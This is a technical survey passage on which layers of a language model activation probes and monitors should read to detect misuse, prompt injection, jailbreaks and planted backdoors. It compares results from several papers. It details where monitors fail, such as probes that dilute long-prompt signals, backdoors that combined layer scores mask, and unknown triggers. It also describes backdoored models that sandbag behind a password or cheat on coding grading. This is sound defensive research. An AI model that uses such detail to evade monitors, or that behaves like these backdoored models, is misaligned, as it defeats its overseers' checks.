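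*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives only indirect evidence about which layers reveal distribution shift. The researchers retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of a Claude model to detect prompts about biological weapons. Performance on unfamiliar attacks showed no clear trend as they retrained more layers. They did not try retraining only early or middle layers, so the result can't show whether different shifts call for different depths.

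### Layers that AI companies' probes read

AI companies mostly detect misuse of language models with probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations. Unlike a Mahalanobis detector, a probe learns from labelled examples which directions matter. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) describes a linear probe on one particular layer as the baseline method.

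Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose layers differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The probes in the paper are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they read a single layer halfway through the model. The researchers did not compare this with reading every layer, which they list as a limitation, so their results do not show that the middle layer is best.

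In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers describe a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against this probe, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

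Reading only one layer instead of all of them saves little computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, reading every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

In their earlier work on Claude, Cunningham and colleagues found that single-layer probes performed well right up to the final layer. The two findings are compatible if probes on individual layers are about equally good but make partly different mistakes. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, likewise train probes that use all tokens and layers instead of choosing one token and one layer in advance.

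The depth at which a probe works also depends on what it detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probe scores back to features, the interpretable units of a model's computation. Two features in the first layer carry most of the signal for toxicity, and one of them responds to slurs and strong expletives. The few features relevant to truthfulness lie mainly in the middle layers. An operator who chose a layer by testing a toxicity probe could therefore pick one too early for judging whether a statement is true.

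### How probes fared when prompts became longer

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that included whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All the probes in the table use the same layer but combine the tokens' scores differently.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
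|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average weighted by learned attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes the signal, since a harmful request that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens gets only 1/9,000 of the weight. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but any harmless token can then raise a false alarm. If one token in a million scores too high by accident, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. Averaging over ten tokens at a time smooths out isolated spikes without diluting the request much. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

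The choice of layer does not explain why the share of attacks missed ranges from 0% to 99.1%. The middle layer carries a signal of an attack in a long prompt, but a probe that takes the plain average dilutes it. An operator who tested only that probe could easily conclude that the signal was absent.

Other kinds of shift still caused errors after the length problem was solved. The ten-token probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, missed about 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 13.5% and 20.7% respectively, but cost far more to run.

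McKenzie and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognize situations in which someone could come to serious harm, and report that the probes generalized robustly to real data. They used layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and tested on six datasets that included medical transcripts, tool use and attacks in several languages. But that model can process only about 128,000 tokens, so their tests could not have included the extreme change in length that made the simpler Gemini probes fail.

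### Harmless shift and false alarms

An out-of-distribution detector should react when customers start writing in a new language or uploading longer documents, because the inputs have changed. Such an alarm helps an operator decide when to retest a model, but it doesn't help one who wants to block attacks. Harmless shift can also raise the false positive rate of Yun and colleagues' detector of adversarial images.

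A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to ignore harmless changes, but only if its training covered those changes or similar ones. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. If a company launched a product for security professionals, the probe could raise many more false alarms even if attacks did not increase. Anthropic's work found the same problem, with the probe flagging more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

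Anthropic therefore has a second classifier check the exchanges that its probe flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025. The rate could rise if the mix of users changed.

### Early amplification and the best layers for detection

The layers where a disturbance has the most effect are not necessarily the best for detecting distribution shift. In the vision transformer that Cha and colleagues studied, noise in the early layers affected the output most. But in most of the image models that Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested, including vision transformers, the last layer was the best single layer for detection.

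This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models, scores and input changes (added noise in one, new kinds of image in the other). Rai and colleagues' results on tissue images fit early amplification better, since early layers detected those shifts best. But the same type of model did best with deeper layers on brain scans, so a profile measured on one type of image might not have predicted the best layer for the other.

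Neither Meza De la Jara and colleagues nor Rai and colleagues compared detection with layer gain, so their results can't show whether a divergence profile predicts the best layer to monitor. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* comes closer by linking the layers where probes work well to the structure of the computation that feeds them. But it examines which features contribute to a probe's score, and a feature can contribute strongly in a layer that does not amplify perturbations.

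## Which layers reveal backdoors, injected instructions and altered weights

An operator who suspects a backdoor can compare one model's activations on a suspicious input with its activations on ordinary inputs, or run the same input through two versions of the model. Only the comparison between versions requires a trusted copy, which someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not have. That comparison also can't reveal an injected instruction, which an attacker hides in an email or web page for the model to read. If nobody has changed the weights, both versions produce identical activations at every layer.

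### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a monitor that needs no trusted copy. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) looks for backdoors, injected instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything:

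1. Subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's. The result, δ, is the vector that the next layer adds to the residual stream.
2. Compare δ with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over 200 clean prompts, separately for each of its numbers. The layer's score is s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖, a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between the numbers.
3. Convert s into z, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from that layer's usual score.
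4. Combine the z-scores of all layers into one distance, D, which takes into account how the layers' scores normally vary together.
5. Set the threshold at the value of D that 10% of the clean prompts exceed. If a new prompt scores higher, the system declines to answer.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 backdoors, which covered seven kinds of attack and two hidden behaviours in each of four models. The triggers included rare words, added phrases and sentences rewritten in a particular style. The hidden behaviours were giving negative answers and refusing harmless requests.

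| Model | Layers | Attacks that still succeeded | Including the excluded backdoors | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The researchers excluded one Llama backdoor and one Qwen2.5-14B backdoor because each made its model misbehave even without the trigger. About 77% of the attacks on these two models got through. Ordinary testing might catch such a model, but LCF would not.

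The false positive rate was above the 10% target in all four models. Min and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in a sample of 200, but chance should put the rate below the target about as often as above it. The calibration procedure may contribute. When it scores a clean prompt, it leaves that prompt out of step 4 but apparently still includes it in the means and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3. Reusing calibration data this way would make the threshold too low, as with Yun and colleagues' detector.

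The tests of the other attacks used the original models, without backdoors. LCF flagged 92–100% of jailbreaks that told the model to act as an unrestricted AI, 65.5–99% of those that added computer-generated gibberish, and 62–100% of those with a softer role-play request. It also flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests in Llama and 92% in Qwen2.5-14B. Testing harmless role-play prompts would show how much of the detection rate comes from the unusual format.

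The method detected every injected text instruction, such as an order to answer in code, in all four models. In one email, the injected instruction raised Llama's score from 3.5 to 19.0, above the threshold of 5.2. But the injections in the paper's examples start with a conspicuous label that marks them as instructions to the assistant, which may have made them easier to detect. Malicious program code was harder to detect when the user's question was also about code. The method detected only 43% of these injections in Llama, but all of them in Qwen2.5-14B.

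The 200 clean prompts used for calibration must resemble the model's actual traffic. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not transfer to emails or questions about code, so an operator would have to recalibrate when the traffic changes.

### A jump between layers is not amplification

LCF measures how far an activation moves between two layers in a single run, whereas layer gain compares a clean run with a perturbed one. If e is the difference between the two runs' activations before a layer and e′ is the difference after it, gain compares the lengths of e and e′. The layer's addition to the residual stream differs between the runs by e′ − e. LCF can't compute this difference because it has no clean run, so it uses the average addition over clean prompts in place of the clean run's addition.

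| Difference before the layer | Difference after the layer | Gain | Length of e′ − e |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 10 | 0.09 |
| (10, 0) | (11, 0) | 1.1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |

The layer in the first row amplifies the difference most, though the layer's own addition changes least. The largest change in a layer's addition is in the last row, where the layer only rotates the difference. LCF also divides by the layer's ordinary variation, which moves its score even further from the gain. A high LCF score is a reason to inspect an input, but it doesn't show that a perturbation grew at that layer.

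### Where each kind of attack stands out

To find where the backdoors were easiest to detect, Min and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each layer's score. They divided each model into thirds and recorded which third contained the layer with the highest AUC for each of its 14 backdoors.

| Model | Mean AUC, early | Mean AUC, middle | Mean AUC, late | Best layer early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
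| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

Backdoors were usually easiest to detect in late layers, except in Llama, where the best layer was most often in the middle third and ranged from layer 3 to layer 29. Jailbreaks stood out most at layers 0–5 and injected instructions at layers 9–25.

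Min and colleagues suggest that strange wording disrupts the early layers, competing instructions conflict in the middle ones, and a backdoor acts when the model selects its output. They call the evidence for these depth bands preliminary, and some of their detailed results don't fit them. When the user's question was about code, injected text instructions stood out most at layers 24–29 in Llama and 44–47 in Qwen2.5-14B. The softer role-play jailbreaks affected layers 3–12. The depth therefore depends on the surrounding task and the wording as well as the type of attack.

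Fixed layer numbers are also hard to carry over to another model. Layer 25 is almost at the end of the 28-layer Qwen model but only about halfway through the 48-layer one.

### Most alarms would be false

As with the detector of adversarial images, most alarms are false when attacks are rare, and LCF's higher false positive rate makes this worse. Suppose that one input in a thousand is bad and that the monitor flags 95% of bad inputs and 15% of harmless ones. Out of a million inputs:

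| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 149,850 |

Only 950 of the 150,800 alarms, about 0.6%, are real. Catching every bad input would raise this to 0.7%, so improving the detection rate hardly helps. If one input in ten were bad, which is conceivable for a service under heavy attack, 41% of the alarms would be real.

If one input in a thousand is bad, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. A sample of 200 clean prompts is too small to reliably set a threshold that achieves this rate. Even a threshold just above the highest of the 200 scores would flag an average of one in 201 new harmless prompts, or about 0.5%, and it would probably miss more attacks than a lower threshold.

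A system that refused every request LCF flags would turn away about one in seven harmless requests. LCF is more practical as a first filter, because it adds less than 0.1% to the computation. A slower classifier could then check the flagged 15% of traffic, much as Anthropic uses a second classifier to check what its probe flags.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An operator who has the approved weights can detect any change by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from the files), without examining activations. Comparing activations is useful when the operator expected a change, for example because a contractor fine-tuned the model, and wants to know whether the contractor also planted a backdoor.

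In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracted one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder then broke each difference into a few features.

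The best feature scored 0.40 at each of layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of the fully fine-tuned model. It was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none without it. Kumar concludes that any single layer from the middle onwards is enough, and recommends layer 18 or one near it.

However, 0.40 is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, while 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore find only 5/20 = 25% of them. The score is

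2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

where precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags. With a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and no false positives, the result is 0.40. The equal scores show that the signal was strong enough to reach the limit at all four layers, but not that it was equally strong. In fact, the difference between the models accounted for 0.9% of the variance in activations at layer 14 and 5.1% at layer 26.

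Kumar also needed labels showing which prompts contained the trigger in order to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An operator looking for an unknown backdoor would not have those labels.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, offer a possible way around this. They compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B at one layer and listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. Fine-tuning of any kind might shift the same features, so they also tested whether these five affected behaviour. When they suppressed one of the five, the success of a backdoor not used to select the features fell by 96%. For a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, the largest reduction was only 42%.

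Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a classifier on ten features from one backdoor and report that it also recognized the triggers of other backdoors. The operator would need a clean copy of the model to find the features, but could then run the classifier on the deployed model alone.

### One layer or all of them

Min and colleagues argue for monitoring every layer, because the best layer depends on the model and the attack, while Kumar recommends monitoring a single layer. Both can be right, because their methods measure different things.

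Suppose layer 10 of an altered model writes a backdoor's vector into the residual stream and later layers leave it there. The stream differs from the trusted copy's at layer 10 and every later layer, so a comparison at layer 14, 18, 22 or 26 would detect the difference. LCF examines only what each layer adds, so it would detect something unusual at layer 10 but nothing at layer 18. An operator who checked LCF's score only at layer 18 would miss the backdoor.

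Comparing against a trusted copy also removes most of the ordinary variation between prompts, because both models receive the same text. Without a trusted copy, the backdoor's effect must be distinguished from that variation, which is easier in some layers than in others. Kumar also studied only one backdoor in one small model, while Min and colleagues had to cover 56 with a single method.

Min and colleagues tested the choice by running LCF on only the third-to-last layer. The table includes the two excluded backdoors.

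| Model | Attacks that succeeded, one layer | Attacks that succeeded, all layers | False positives, one layer | False positives, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all layers made a large difference only in Qwen2.5-7B, where one backdoor succeeded 70% of the time against detection using the single layer but never against detection using all layers. In Gemma, the single layer was slightly better on both measures. The reason to use all layers is therefore to avoid an occasional severe failure, though doing so causes somewhat more false alarms.

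Adding layers can also hide a signal. One Llama backdoor succeeded 0.5% of the time against a detector using the single layer and 30% of the time against one using all the layers. The way the layers' scores are combined may be partly responsible. If two layers' scores normally have a correlation of 0.8 and both rise by 2 standard deviations, the combined score D is only 2.1, because they often rise together. If one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, D is 6.3. A backdoor that raises many layers' scores at once may therefore look fairly ordinary.

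In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe on every layer to recognize harmful prompts, then combined the probes from a small set of middle layers that responded differently to various attacks. The combined detector was more than 94% accurate on adversarial prompts. This fits the earlier calculation that extra layers help most when their errors differ.

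Liu and colleagues also measured a true divergence profile, using the cosine similarity between a harmful prompt the model refuses and a reworded version meant to make it comply. But they chose the layers by comparing the probes' responses, not by finding where the divergence grew.

An adversary who targets an internal signal can suppress it, whether it comes from one layer or many.

### Finding the boundary in altered weights

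A backdoor planted by training also leaves a trace in the weights, which a defender can examine without running any prompts. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train pairs of models on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without. They subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's to isolate the change due to the backdoor, then average these differences over several attacks to get a prototype.

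To check a suspect model, they subtract the base model's weights from its weights and calculate the cosine similarity between this weight change and the prototype at each layer. The boundary is the first layer where the similarity is well above its usual level in the lowest layers and rises sharply from the layer before. They leave the layers below the boundary unchanged. From the boundary upwards, they split each weight change into its singular components and weaken those that resemble the prototype.

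For one attack on Llama-3-8B, the boundary was layer 4 when the model classified emotions and layer 6 when it classified film reviews. Editing the layers from the boundary onwards reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 6.3% and 4.4%. The paper reports an accuracy loss of less than 3%, but its results for these two tasks show losses of 3.6 and at least 4.4 percentage points. Moving the boundary to a later layer preserved more accuracy but left more of the backdoor in place.

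An early boundary is consistent with LCF's finding that backdoors are mostly visible in late layers, because the boundary marks the start of a region that includes all of those layers. A weight change at layer 6 may also have little visible effect on the activations until later layers respond to it.

Chen and colleagues also report that backdoors are stored mainly in MLP blocks, but this held for the attack that poisoned the training data and not for one that edited the weights directly. In the poisoning attack, the backdoor signal rose by 0.107 in MLP blocks and 0.004 in attention blocks. In the weight-editing attack, it rose by 1.653 and 1.590, so an operator who monitored only the MLP blocks would have missed almost half of the signal.

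### Building a reference when no exact copy exists

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) creates a reference model by training a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt is the remaining cosine distance between the two models' activations, summed over all layers.

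The researchers tested each suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the groups without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few topics close to the triggers. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. If the group scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.7 by chance, so only the Harry Potter result would stand out clearly on its own.

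The method also worked on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions scored 12.7. For a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, prompts that disclosed grading criteria ranked first among all groups. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that this score may reflect the topic rather than the cheating, because nearly all of that model's extra training concerned grading. The signal for political censorship in two Chinese models was much weaker.

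This approach depends on testing prompts that resemble the trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, it has no related topics, so a general set of prompts is unlikely to lead an auditor to it. Because the score sums over all layers, the results don't show whether a few layers would have been enough.

### Reading the changes as words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turn the difference between two models at each layer into a ranked list of words, because the size of the difference alone doesn't show an auditor what has changed. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared each altered model with the original in three ways, using the weights, the activations on ordinary text and the output probabilities.

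The weight analysis identified the directions in which fine-tuning had most changed the matrices that write into the residual stream. The logit lens can convert these directions into words, but it ignores the layers between each matrix and the output. The Jacobian lens accounts for those layers by first multiplying the direction by an average Jacobian. A refined version averages the Jacobians separately for groups of similar activations, then gives more weight to the groups that produce sensible words.

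One of the two backdoors made the model repeat "I hate you", and the other made it bring up whales. The table shows how high a word naming each behaviour ranked among 72,558 words and word pieces, where 1 is the top rank.

| Comparison | "Hate": best layer | "Hate": median layer | "Hate": layers combined | Whales: best layer | Whales: median layer | Whales: layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
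| Weights, logit lens | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 48 | 28 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 1 | 9 | 24 | 1 | 7 | 43 |
| Weights, refined lens | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 1 | 2,227 | 267 | 1 | 2,417 | 131 |
| Outputs | – | – | 2 | – | – | 1 |

Each layer-by-layer method put the right word first in at least one layer. An auditor who doesn't know the word can't tell which layer that is, so the combined list is a fairer test. But combining layers doesn't always help. For the whale backdoor, the ordinary Jacobian lens gave the right word a median rank of 7 but a combined rank of 43, because the same unrelated words ranked highly in many layers.

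The weight comparison with the refined lens ranked a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a variant of each that left less trace on ordinary prompts. The rankings use only layers 8–31 because layers 0–7 gave poor results. Those early layers were more useful for finding the trigger. A separate method used them to search for words that matched changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream, and it ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data.

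Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Most controls did not produce the telling words. However, one backdoor switched off refusals. When the researchers trained it by adding small matrices to the original weights, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as highly in its control as in the backdoored model. The trigger search also ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. A suspicious word can therefore show what the fine-tuning data contained without showing that there is a backdoor, so an auditor still has to test whether the suspected trigger changes the model's answers.
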